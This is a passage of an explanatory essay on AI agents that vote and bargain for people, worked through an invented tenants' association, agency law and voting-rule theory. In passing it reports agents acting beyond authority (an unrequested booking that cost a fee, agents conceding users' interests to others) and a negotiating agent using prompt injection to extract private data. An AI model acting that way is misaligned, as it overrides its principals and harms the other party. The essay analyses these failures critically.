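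The line between preparing and acting would suit Ana's representative. It could read the landlord's offer, compare fuel prices and draft an opinion without asking, then ask before it sent anything to the group. But an agent has to recognise which steps count as acting. Vogel recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee.

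OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a system that asked before making purchases, required the user to watch while it performed certain critical tasks such as sending email, and refused bank transfers altogether. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, according to the *ChatGPT agent* help page. Refusal may also suit a few acts in Ana's building. Signing a new lease, for example, is important and rare enough that she could do it herself.

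Emails and purchases are easy to recognise, but a vote may be a click on a web page, so a general-purpose agent might treat it as routine unless the developer or the user lists voting among the acts that need approval. Meta's announcement is evidence of how Meta designed Muse's confirmations but not of how well they work, because it gives no figures for how often Muse asks or how often people refuse.

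### When the representative is confident and wrong

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2026 that people in online organisations let a personal AI agent vote for them. The agent would infer their preferences from sources such as their writing and past conversations. It would ask them only if it was unsure how they would vote and thought the issue was important, and would then give them the relevant context.

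Buterin's two conditions correspond to doubt and stakes in the formula. They would save Ana a lot of time, but an agent that applied them separately could skip a question worth asking. Suppose the compromise has a 98% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 2% chance of ending her tenancy, a loss of 200. An agent that treated 98% as certain would vote without asking. But if Ana reads the text carefully and is wrong only 5% of the time, asking her adds 3.3, almost as much as in the original example.

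The larger problem is that the agent decides whether it is unsure, so an overconfident one stops asking too soon. If Ana's representative has misread her complaint about the cold and is therefore 95% sure that the compromise suits her, it won't ask her, even though her answer could correct the mistake.

Habermolt has a version of this problem, because each agent decides whether it remembers enough about its user to join a deliberation alone. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. The agents apparently missed differences between people that a few questions would have revealed. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users who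 chose to be interviewed may differ from those who didn't.

Agents with longer notes about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). So a long file on Ana is a poor sign that an agent understands her well enough to speak for her without asking.

A second system that checks the representative's actions, as Sentinel does for Muse, can catch a vote that breaks one of Ana's rules. To catch a misunderstanding of Ana, it would need evidence beyond the notes the representative uses, such as her answers to a few questions that the representative hasn't seen.

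With fixed triggers, the decision to ask doesn't depend on how confident anyone is. Ana could require her representative to ask before it votes on any change to her rent or lease, and before it reveals anything about her job or health. Some questions would have obvious answers, but there are few enough such votes in a year that she could answer every question. The triggers wouldn't help with a matter she hadn't thought to list.

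Random checks would cover some of those. The platform could take votes about which the representative was confident and run the same blind comparison as for uncorrected opinions. If the representative claimed 95% confidence on 20 such votes and Ana agreed with only 14, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because an agent that was right 95% of the time would do so badly only about once in 3,000 sets of 20. Ana's own inconsistency might explain some of the six misses, so the platform could ask her those questions again on another day.

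If most of the misses remained, the platform could treat the representative's 95% as 70% from then on. The representative would then calculate that asking Ana about the compromise adds 3.4, so it would ask her.

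## Whether agreements already made should bind the person

Suppose Ana's representative in the invented tenants' association votes for the compromise on Thursday without asking her, and tells the landlord that she accepts the new rent. On Monday the landlord pays a glazier a deposit for her windows. On Tuesday Ana reads the report and wants to get out of the deal.

Until Monday, Ana could change her mind without harming anyone else. Now the landlord has spent money, and Tomas has turned down a relative's offer of a warm room for the winter because he expects new heating. Letting Ana cancel would leave them both worse off because of her software's mistake, while holding her to the agreement would make her pay for years under a promise she never gave.

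The association's vote should normally stand once voting has closed. But Ana's lease requires her own signature, so the landlord needs a separate agreement with her.

His spending counts in his favour only if he had good reason to think Ana was committed. If the minutes recorded "yes, by representative, not reviewed", he could have avoided the loss with one phone call. But if Ana had told him in writing that her representative could settle the rent, he had no reason to call.

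### How a right to reject can strengthen a negotiator

A representative that needs Ana's approval can't promise anything, but Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that such a limit can be a strength. He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, including the lost bet, so the seller, who knows about the bet, can only take $16,000 or keep the house. An agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months has the same advantage, provided the seller knows about the limit.

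Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, models international negotiation as a "two-level game". Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then the people behind each of them accept or reject it. Those people can't amend it without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the set of agreements a side would ratify its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

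Take an invented negotiation over the rent on Ana's flat. The landlord accepts any rise of 2% or more. Her representative thinks a warm flat is worth up to 6%, but Ana would ratify only up to 4%. Assume that the two sides know these limits and always settle halfway between them:

| Who has to approve the deal | Possible rises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% to 6% | 4% |
| Ana, who accepts up to 4% | 2% to 4% | 3% |
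| The landlord's bank, which requires at least 3% | 3% to 6% | 4.5% |
| Both Ana and the bank | 3% to 4% | 3.5% |
| Ana, if she accepts only up to 1.5% | None | No deal |

Ana's right to reject saves her a percentage point, although her representative bargains no better than before. The saving shrinks if the landlord also has somebody to answer to. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* analyses that situation and finds that a tightly constrained negotiator gets a better deal from one whose constraint is loose or moderate. But the opposite can happen when the sides lack full information.

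Negotiators do use such limits. During the Panama Canal talks, according to Putnam, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Sophie Meunier and two co-authors argue that institutional constraints on the European Union's negotiators explain its frequent successes in trade talks with the United States. Before the Falklands War, however, Britain and Argentina rejected several tentative agreements at home, and it became clear that no agreement would win approval in both countries.

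Ana therefore has a reason to understate her limit, but not by too much. Suppose she doesn't know the landlord's minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If she gives her true limit of 4%, she pays 3% on average, one point below her limit. If she claims a limit of 3%, she still always gets a deal and saves 1.5 points on average. If she claims 2%, half of the negotiations fail, and her average saving falls to about 1.1 points.

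Ana might also reject a deal she prefers to no deal, because she expects a better offer next week. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that earlier models mostly ignored this possibility, even though a rejection often reopens talks. In his model, everybody prefers any agreement to none, and the person who ratifies can hold out for more. Under these conditions, a ratification requirement helps the negotiator in nearly all cases. The exceptions involve very impatient negotiators and goods that are hard to divide.

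Schelling noticed that being out of reach can help in a negotiation. If Ana is on her evening shift with her phone off, and her representative can't go above 4%, the landlord has nobody to persuade. An AI representative that can message her at any moment weakens her position, because the landlord can keep telling it to ask her again. A confirmation step that protects Ana from her representative's mistakes may therefore expose her to more pressure from the landlord.

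How far people exploit such tactics is less certain. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let participants make credible commitments before a bargaining game began. Those responding to offers used commitments to their advantage, but less than the theory predicts.

### What a reversible deal costs the other side

The landlord has to consider what happens if Ana says no after he has started work. Suppose a deal that lasts is worth +10 to him and one that she undoes is worth −20, because he has already paid the glazier. If *q* is the chance that she undoes it, agreeing is worth

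10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* = 10 − 30*q*

He agrees only if this is above zero, so *q* must be below one third. At *q* = 20%, the deal is worth only 4 to him, and he would need to gain 17.5 from a deal that lasts to be as well off as with a certain gain of 10. He may ask for a higher rent to cover the difference, and tenants who always keep their word would pay it too.

The risk grows quickly if he needs all nine households, because one withdrawal ruins the project. If each household independently has a 4% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing the project is 31%. At 5% each, it is 37%, and he won't start.

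Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a negotiator breaks a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which the people at home refuse to ratify. The landlord may be unable to tell which has happened, because a representative that has found a better offer could blame Ana. Putnam writes that the leaders at the 1978 Bonn economic summit worried less about cheating than about whether each could deliver. The Americans worked hard to show that President Carter faced severe limits at home but could still do what he promised.

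Before talks begin, the landlord can protect himself by asking what the representative has authority to agree to. Putnam notes that negotiators often demand this of each other so that nobody can later claim that the people they represent won't accept the deal.

### Representatives that nobody can recall

Sometimes Ana herself would be better off if she could not back out of an agreement. Suppose that she and Tomas could each pay to draught-proof their shared landing. Each contribution costs the household that makes it 6 and is worth 4 to each household (invented values). If both pay, each gains 2. But each is 2 better off not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays.

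Now suppose each of them gives a representative a public instruction that can't be withdrawn: pay if the other representative has the same instruction, and otherwise don't. If Tomas has given this instruction, Ana gains 2 by giving it too, because both then pay, and she gains nothing by refusing. If she could recall her representative after Tomas had paid, she would gain 4 and he would lose 2. Tomas would expect this and keep his money, so being able to override her representative would cost Ana the 2 she could have gained.

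Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) proved a much more general result in *Observable Contracts*. When players send delegates whose contracts everyone knows, any outcome that is Pareto optimal (nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse) can become the only equilibrium of the game. In their example, two competing firms choose how much to produce, and the outcome that is best for both firms means higher prices for everyone else. Two landlords whose AI representatives had binding public instructions could keep rents high in the same way.

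The commitment could begin when the platform publishes Ana's instruction rather than when she writes it. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that contracts keep their strategic value even if the parties can renegotiate them before they become common knowledge. Ana could revise her terms as often as she liked until then.

Much depends on whether Tomas can see Ana's instruction. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the other side observes eliminates the advantage of committing first. If Tomas is already sure what Ana has done, he will treat any surprising report as an error and carry on as planned, so she gains nothing by surprising him. A short summary of her mandate written by an AI model that sometimes makes mistakes could be noisy in this way. But *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) shows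 that delegation can help even when it is unobserved, depending on how the principal directs the delegate, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to find out. A landlord who deals with the same platform in 50 buildings will learn whether its representatives keep to their limits.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more through artificial agents. They used a game in which a group pays into a common fund over several rounds. If the fund misses its target, the members will probably lose the money they kept. Groups whose members all delegated to agents cooperated more and succeeded more often than groups who played for themselves. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to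 contribute less than people.

One explanation is commitment, since somebody who has handed over the whole game can't stop paying halfway through out of temptation or anger at the others. But people may also choose differently when they decide in advance. Celso de Melo and colleagues (2019) found in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* that people cooperated more when programming a self-driving car than when driving it themselves, apparently because programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. If that is the main cause, Ana could keep her right to recall the representative and still cooperate more. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting only half the participants recall their agents during the game.

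Neither experiment involved a representative that interprets a person's wishes in conversation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question.

### How agency law would treat Ana's deal

Courts have long dealt with people who say that someone else had no right to agree for them. Agency law deals with a principal (here Ana), an agent who acts for her, and a third party such as the landlord. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of their users, not as legal agents. Its rules for human agents therefore apply to Ana's representative only by analogy, but they address the same conflict.

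An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. If Ana told a human agent to accept up to 4%, a deal at 3.5% would bind her and one at 5% normally would not.

The exception is apparent authority, under which a deal at 5% can still bind her if the landlord reasonably believed that the representative could make it, and if his belief came from something she had said or done. Suppose she wrote to him, "My representative will settle the rent with you", and didn't mention the 4% limit. He couldn't have known about the limit, so she bears the risk. But the representative can't create this authority by its own statements, so if the landlord relied only on its claim to have full powers, he has no claim against her on that ground.

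A principal can generally revoke actual authority at any time, even if she has promised not to, though she may owe damages for breaking that promise. The few exceptions mostly protect someone who holds the power as security for a debt or a similar interest. This makes it hard to create the theory's delegate who can't be recalled through agency law alone, but Ana could still commit herself by signing a contract with Tomas directly. Revocation also doesn't undo earlier deals, and apparent authority can last until the landlord has reason to know that the actual authority has ended. If Ana switches her representative off on Wednesday without telling him, and a delayed message from it closes a deal on Thursday, that deal might still bind her.

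Ratification in agency law means approving an act that the agent had no authority to perform, which makes the act binding as if the authority had existed from the start. To ratify, Ana has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal before the landlord withdraws. She can also ratify through her conduct. If she knows about the 5% rent and lets the glazier fit the windows, a court could treat that as approval.

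If a court instead regards the representative as a tool, Ana's position may be worse, because a tool's output may simply count as hers, whereas a human agent can exceed its authority. It may also be unclear whose tool it is, since the platform runs it and Ana gives it instructions. American courts have begun to face that question under the hacking statute. In August 2026, Techdirt reported a federal appeals court ruling that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under that statute, and noted that it is difficult to work out which person. The ruling doesn't settle who is a party to a contract.

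Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The Act's rule on electronic errors lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She has to report the mistake promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. This rule would cover Ana if she typed 40% instead of 4% into the landlord's system, but not if her own representative made the mistake.

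A model law on automated contracting, which the United Nations trade law commission adopted in 2024, comes closer. Under it, unless the parties agree otherwise, the landlord couldn't rely on an action by Ana's system if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. This would probably protect Ana from a rent increase of 60% but not from one of 5%. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

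Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a case of this kind, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. Because the software couldn't know that the buyers were making a mistake, the court asked what its programmer had known or believed when he wrote it, and found that he had no knowledge that would undo the contracts. That test would be hard to apply to a modern AI representative, because nobody writes down in advance the price it will agree to.

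### When one representative bargains better than the other

So far the two representatives have been equally skilled. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one is more skilled than the other. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and a first interview of less than ten minutes. The agents never went back to their users for approval. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received the same snowboard he or she already owned. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

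In two parallel versions, each participant was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

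The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices.

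This is a serious problem with relying on ratification to protect people like Ana. She can compare an offer with her own limit, but she can't see the offer that a better representative would have got. If a weak representative gets her a rise of 3.9% when a strong one would have got 2.1%, she willingly ratifies the 3.9% and overpays every month.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that missing information about the users did more harm than poor trading. When it re-ran the markets dozens of times, the choice of model again made more difference than the instructions.

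Instructions had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their users had ranked lower, so that every agent would get one. That is kind when only a book is at stake, but if Ana's representative did the same with her rent, it would be giving away her money without authority, as it did when it backed the full rise for Tomas's sake.

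A skilled agent can also attack the other side. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, some of them over leases, according to 凤凰网. In one, an agent used prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message) to try to make the other side reveal private information. A landlord's agent that extracted Ana's 4% limit this way could insist on 4%. Ana should be free to cancel such a deal however much the landlord has spent, because his own agent caused the problem.

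Giving both sides the same model would narrow the gap but not close it. The landlord can pay for more computing time, and he learns from nine negotiations while each tenant learns from one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could make inequality worse, and considers auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In Ana's building, the tenants could bargain together through one strong representative, or the platform could show each household what the others had agreed to pay. With those figures, Ana would see that 3.9% was a poor result before she ratified it.

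Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". This overstates the gap in contract law, which already covers much of what happens when Ana's representative says yes, but it is fair about harder questions, such as what a representative owes the other side. In October the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms on this. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, Anthropic is also considering how often agents should consult their users and how suspicious they should be of each other. It has explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to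 comment.

### Ways to protect both sides

A signed document of that kind is one of four arrangements that could protect the landlord without leaving Ana at the mercy of her software:

| Arrangement | What the landlord can rely on | What Ana keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional agreement | Nothing until Ana approves | A free choice | He may wait indefinitely |
| Ratification deadline | A definite answer by a fixed date | A free choice until then | She may miss the date |
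| Published mandate | Any deal within the stated powers | Protection outside them | It can reveal her limit |
| Compensation | Repayment of his costs if she withdraws | A way out at a price | She may be unable to pay |

A deadline works by letting people wait before they spend money. If the landlord knows that Ana has until Sunday evening, he can hold off paying the glazier until Monday. If a rejection before then costs him 1 instead of 20, he can accept a chance of rejection of up to 91% (10/11) instead of one third. The window should be short, because he is holding his offer open while she is free to look for a better one. She should only be able to answer yes or no, since proposing changes would restart the bargaining. If she doesn't answer, there should be no deal, since he has lost little by then.

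A mandate avoids the wait, but Ana should not publish the number, because a landlord who knows that the representative can go to 4% may refuse to take less. She could publish the kind of decision it can make, such as "may agree a new rent, may not change the length of the lease," and keep the amount private. The platform would then confirm whether a signed final offer fell within her limit. It should check only one offer in each negotiation, because otherwise the landlord could find the limit by trying 6%, 5.5% and so on.

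Compensation suits cases where the money is already gone. If Ana repays the landlord's deposit of, say, £400, he is no worse off than if they had never agreed, and she will withdraw only if escaping the deal is worth more than £400 to her. But a tenant who rejects a rent rise because she has lost working hours may not have £400, so the people who most need a right to buy their way out could be unable to use it. It would also be hard to put a price on Tomas's loss of a warm room for the winter.

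When the representative exceeds its mandate, the company that provides it is a better source of the money. Under American agency law, a human agent who claims authority he lacks can owe the third party damages. Software has no money of its own, so the rule protects the landlord only if someone else pays. The provider can spread the cost over all its users and can do more than Ana or the landlord to prevent the error. It shouldn't have to pay when the representative stayed within a mandate Ana now regrets.

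On this basis, Ana can refuse the new lease on Tuesday. She had told her representative to oppose the full rise, she had written nothing to the landlord, and the minutes recorded its vote as unreviewed. The landlord should have called her before he paid the glazier. If the platform had certified to him that the deal was within her mandate, its provider should refund his deposit. If Ana herself had written to him that the representative could settle the rent, she would have to keep the agreement or cover his costs.

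## What individual errors and overrides do to the collective result

One wrong vote can decide the outcome in an association of nine households but rarely does in a larger group, where the result depends on the combined effect of all the mistakes.

Suppose that 1,000 members of an invented housing cooperative vote through AI representatives on two proposals, and that 520 of them want B and 480 want A. If every representative has a 10% chance of recording the wrong vote, B loses 52 votes on average and gains 48, so the expected result is 516 to 484. A would win only about 4% of the time. If *e* is the error rate, then

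expected lead = (1 − 2*e*) × true lead

Random errors therefore shrink B's lead, but B stays ahead on average as long as representatives are right more than half of the time.

Now suppose that the representatives record every A supporter correctly but record 10% of B's supporters for A, perhaps because the model they run on is biased toward A. A wins by 532 to 468. The representatives made only 52 mistakes, about half as many as in the first case, but still changed the outcome. Even 21 such mistakes would have been enough. A developer could still truthfully advertise these representatives as having "95% accuracy".

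B wins again only if at least 33 of the 52 people notice and correct their votes, since 33 corrections give B 501 votes to 499. If they revised as rarely as Habermolt's users do, only four or five would correct their votes.

### Evidence that representatives make the same mistakes

Habermolt's opinions give some reason to expect shared errors. Agents that didn't consult their users wrote opinions that were more alike than those written after an interview, and Low and colleagues found the same for agents that users ran elsewhere:

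| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's agent wrote it without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent that the user ran elsewhere submitted it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 0.649 | 33 |

The agents in the middle row probably ran on a wider range of models. If one model's habits had caused the sameness, these agents' opinions should have differed more, but they didn't. Low and colleagues conclude that language models in general probably converge on topics like these.

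People who join the same platform may really agree, so similar opinions aren't necessarily errors. The few corrections that users made are better evidence of the direction of the errors. Users wrote 15 complaints to their agents, and a recurring one was that the agent had put things too strongly. One user, for example, changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". All the platform's agents are instructed not to hedge, so they could all exaggerate in the same way, which would make bold proposals look more popular than they are. The sample is tiny, and about half of the complaints followed an email that pointed users to likely mistakes.

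*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) gave two models survey profiles of real American voters and had them predict each person's vote in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly and came within 3.1 percentage points of the true Democratic share. But it put that share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. In all three elections, both models underestimated Democratic support among men and among people with no more than a high school education.

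The errors for men and women partly cancelled out in the total, which made the overall result look more accurate than the individual predictions. A 3.1-point error would still be enough to reverse a vote of 520 to 480. Asking Claude again doesn't correct the errors, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

The remedies that Qi and colleagues tried had mixed results. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points with no significant loss of accuracy, but leaving out race raised its average error across racial groups by about 40%. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its worst racial error in 2020 from 12 to 26 points, although that error was for a group of only 89 Native American voters. A developer can't tell in advance which changes will help, so they have to test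 each one against real people's choices. An interview might give a model better information than a survey profile does.

Giving people different models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would mean that they always erred together). In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had an error correlation, ρ, of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that *N* agents are worth:

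effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 1,000 of them only about 1.5.

These figures overstate the problem for voting, because forecasters are all looking for the same answer, while representatives of different people should often disagree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. The danger is greatest when representatives know little about the people they represent and fall back on a common default. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models given rich personal information predicted people's answers only modestly better than the same models without it. Discussion could also add shared errors. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which groups of interacting agents developed biases that none of them had alone.

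### Random errors with three options

Random errors tend to cancel out when there are only two options, but with three or more they can reverse the result even if no representative is biased. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this problem while building a system for a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between two organisations that might receive a donation. From these choices, the system learned a model of each person's preferences, which was right about 90% of the time on such pairs. For every new donation, the system predicts how each person would rank the possible recipients and combines the predictions using a voting rule, an approach the researchers call virtual democracy.

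They wanted a rule that would usually give the same result from the predicted rankings as from the true ones, and compared two kinds:

- **The Borda count** gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The rule orders the options by their total points.
- **Pairwise-majority-consistent rules** compare the options two at a time. If every pair has a majority winner and there are no cycles, these results form a single order, and the rule has to return it.

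Habermolt's Schulze method belongs to the second family, and Kahng and colleagues list it there by name.

To describe the errors, they use the Mallows model. Each person has a true ranking, and the representative's version of it is drawn at random with probability

P(ranking) = φᵈ / *Z*

Here *d* is the number of pairs that the representative puts in the wrong order, φ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when predictions are worse, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Errors are independent from one person to the next. The representative is more likely to swap two options that a person ranks next to each other than two that the person ranks far apart.

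Suppose that 1,000 people have these true rankings (invented figures):

| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | A | B | C |
| 450 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 550 to 450, so A wins under the Schulze method. With φ at 0.25, a representative puts neighbouring options in the right order 80% of the time. A and B are neighbours in the larger group's ranking, so about 110 of its 550 representatives swap them. They are at opposite ends of the smaller group's ranking, so only about 39 of its 450 representatives do. B now beats A by about 521 to 479, and the Schulze method picks B about 97% of the time.

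Kahng and colleagues proved that this can happen under any rule in the family, however accurate the predictions are, as long as they aren't perfect. With three or more options and enough voters, there is always some set of true rankings with clear majorities that random errors will almost certainly reorder. But they also proved that under the Borda count, if two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors swap them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap has to be larger when the predictions are less accurate. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count never swapped a pair when φ was 0.3 or less.

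In the example, B beats A in the Borda count by 1,450 points to 1,100 with the true rankings, and by about 1,321 to 1,072 with the errors. The Borda count is stable here because it picks B even when every ballot is correct, although 550 of the 1,000 people prefer A. The theorem shows that errors are unlikely to change the Borda winner, but not that the Borda winner should have won.

Shared errors can also change the result of a Borda count. If the representatives of the 450 all place A second instead of last, A gains 450 points and wins 1,550 to 1,450.

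The theorem about the Schulze method is a weak reason to distrust Habermolt's past results. It proves that bad cases exist without showing how common they are, and it concerns large groups, while Habermolt has had about 17 opinions per deliberation. To compare voting rules, Low and colleagues also applied Bradley-Terry to the same rankings. This method orders the options as the Borda count does when every ranking is complete. Its winners matched participants better than a single AI model's statement in 57% of clear verdicts from one AI judge and 88% from the other. The Schulze method's winners did slightly better, at 62% and 93%. But both judges relied on the stored profiles, including the mistakes in them.

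### New proposals in old rankings

Habermolt also creates ranking errors of its own by inserting each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking. Low and colleagues call this starting position unbiased, which is true within a single ranking, but a statement in the middle of everyone's ranking can do very well in pairwise comparisons.

In the original rankings, four of the nine households in Ana's building put acceptance first, three put refusal first, and two put the counter-offer first. A new proposal then arrives. Before anybody has read it, it goes second on all nine ballots, because second is the median of three places, and the options below it move down. It wins, beating acceptance by five to four, refusal by six to three and the counter-offer by seven to two.

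This can't happen when the number of old proposals is even, because then at least one of them is in the top half of at least half the rankings. On Habermolt, the error lasts only until the representatives read the new proposal and move it. But an association that votes at nine o'clock could end up with a proposal that arrived at five to nine. It could prevent this by not letting a new proposal win until most representatives have actually ranked it.

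### When an override contradicts the rest of the ballot

A person's own correction can introduce an error too. Suppose that three households vote separately on the new heating and on the rent rise, and that the landlord will install the heating only if the rise passes. The representatives of Ana and one neighbour vote yes to both, and the third household's votes no to both. Ana sees the rise on her phone and changes that vote to no, but leaves the other one alone:

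| | Heating | Rent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, after her override | Yes | No |
| First neighbour | Yes | Yes |
| Second neighbour | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Before Ana's override, the heating and the rise had both passed by two to one. The association has now voted for the heating without the rise, a combination the landlord isn't offering.

Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, analyse the same problem in liquid democracy, where a member can give different issues to different delegates and end up with a ballot that contradicts itself. They call an agenda "simple" if every contradiction comes down to a clash between at most two votes, such as yes to heating and no to the rise. They report that majority voting on a simple agenda always gives a consistent result if every ballot is consistent. The trouble in Ana's building therefore came entirely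 from her ballot, and a check on each ballot would have prevented it.

Christoff and Grossi suggest such a check. Each member starts with a complete and consistent ballot and copies their delegates' votes only if the result is still consistent. Christoff and Grossi consider it highly unrealistic to expect people to watch all their delegates for contradictions, but software can do it instantly. When Ana votes no to the rise, the platform could tell her that the heating depends on it and ask which vote she wants to change. It shouldn't choose for her, because she may have misunderstood the offer or may want to give up the heating too.

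Checking each ballot isn't enough when three votes depend on one another. Suppose the landlord would pay for either the heating or the windows, but needs the rise if he has to do both. One household votes yes to all three. Another wants only the heating and no rise, and a third wants only the windows and no rise. Each ballot makes sense, but the heating and the windows both pass two to one while the rise the landlord needs to do both fails by the same margin. To avoid this, the association would have to vote on whole packages, and an override would then replace Ana's choice of package rather than one part of it.

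### Overrides after seeing the count

If Ana can see everybody's votes and not just her own representative's, she may change her own vote for tactical reasons. Suppose that the nine households count only first choices, and that the provisional result is four for acceptance, three for refusal and two for the counter-offer. Ana and the other household that wants the counter-offer can see that it will lose, so they switch to refusal, which wins five to four. If the three households that prefer refusal had switched to the counter-offer first, it would have won five to four. Each switch makes sense for the households that make it, but the outcome depends on which group switches first.

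The association can avoid this by showing each person their own representative's vote and keeping the running total secret until the deadline. Habermolt can't easily do so, because it recalculates the winner after each edit and its deliberations have no set end.

Representatives could vote strategically much better than people can, since they can monitor the count continuously. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests for strategic voting by giving a model a voter's true ranking and everyone else's ballots, then comparing the model's vote with the ballot that would have served that voter best.

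People can also exaggerate in advance, and the Borda count does worse than the Schulze method when they do. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, B wins the Borda count if the ballots are honest and accurate. If 400 of the 550 people who prefer A tell their representatives that they like B least, B drops to 1,050 points and A wins with 1,100. They would have no need to exaggerate under the Schulze method, because A wins with honest ballots. An association that chooses the Borda count to protect itself from its representatives' mistakes therefore gives its members a stronger reason to mislead those representatives.

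Ana might also mislead her representative because she doesn't trust it. Suppose she has noticed that it always settles for a rise one percentage point above the limit she gives it. If her real limit is 4%, she should tell it 3%. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves more generally that the most someone can gain by misreporting to their representative equals the gap between the best result it could have obtained for them and the one it obtains when they are honest. If the representative is perfectly loyal, the gap is zero and they have no reason to lie to it.

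But a perfectly loyal representative would cast the misleading ballot itself if that helped Ana. If the association required every ballot to match the ranking the person gave, Ana could get the same ballot by giving a false ranking, so she would again have a reason to lie. The paper proves that no restriction on representatives can be binding, keep people's instructions truthful and leave the representatives' abilities intact. The association's best defence is probably a rule and a secret count that leave little to gain from exaggerating.

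### More influence for people with time to check

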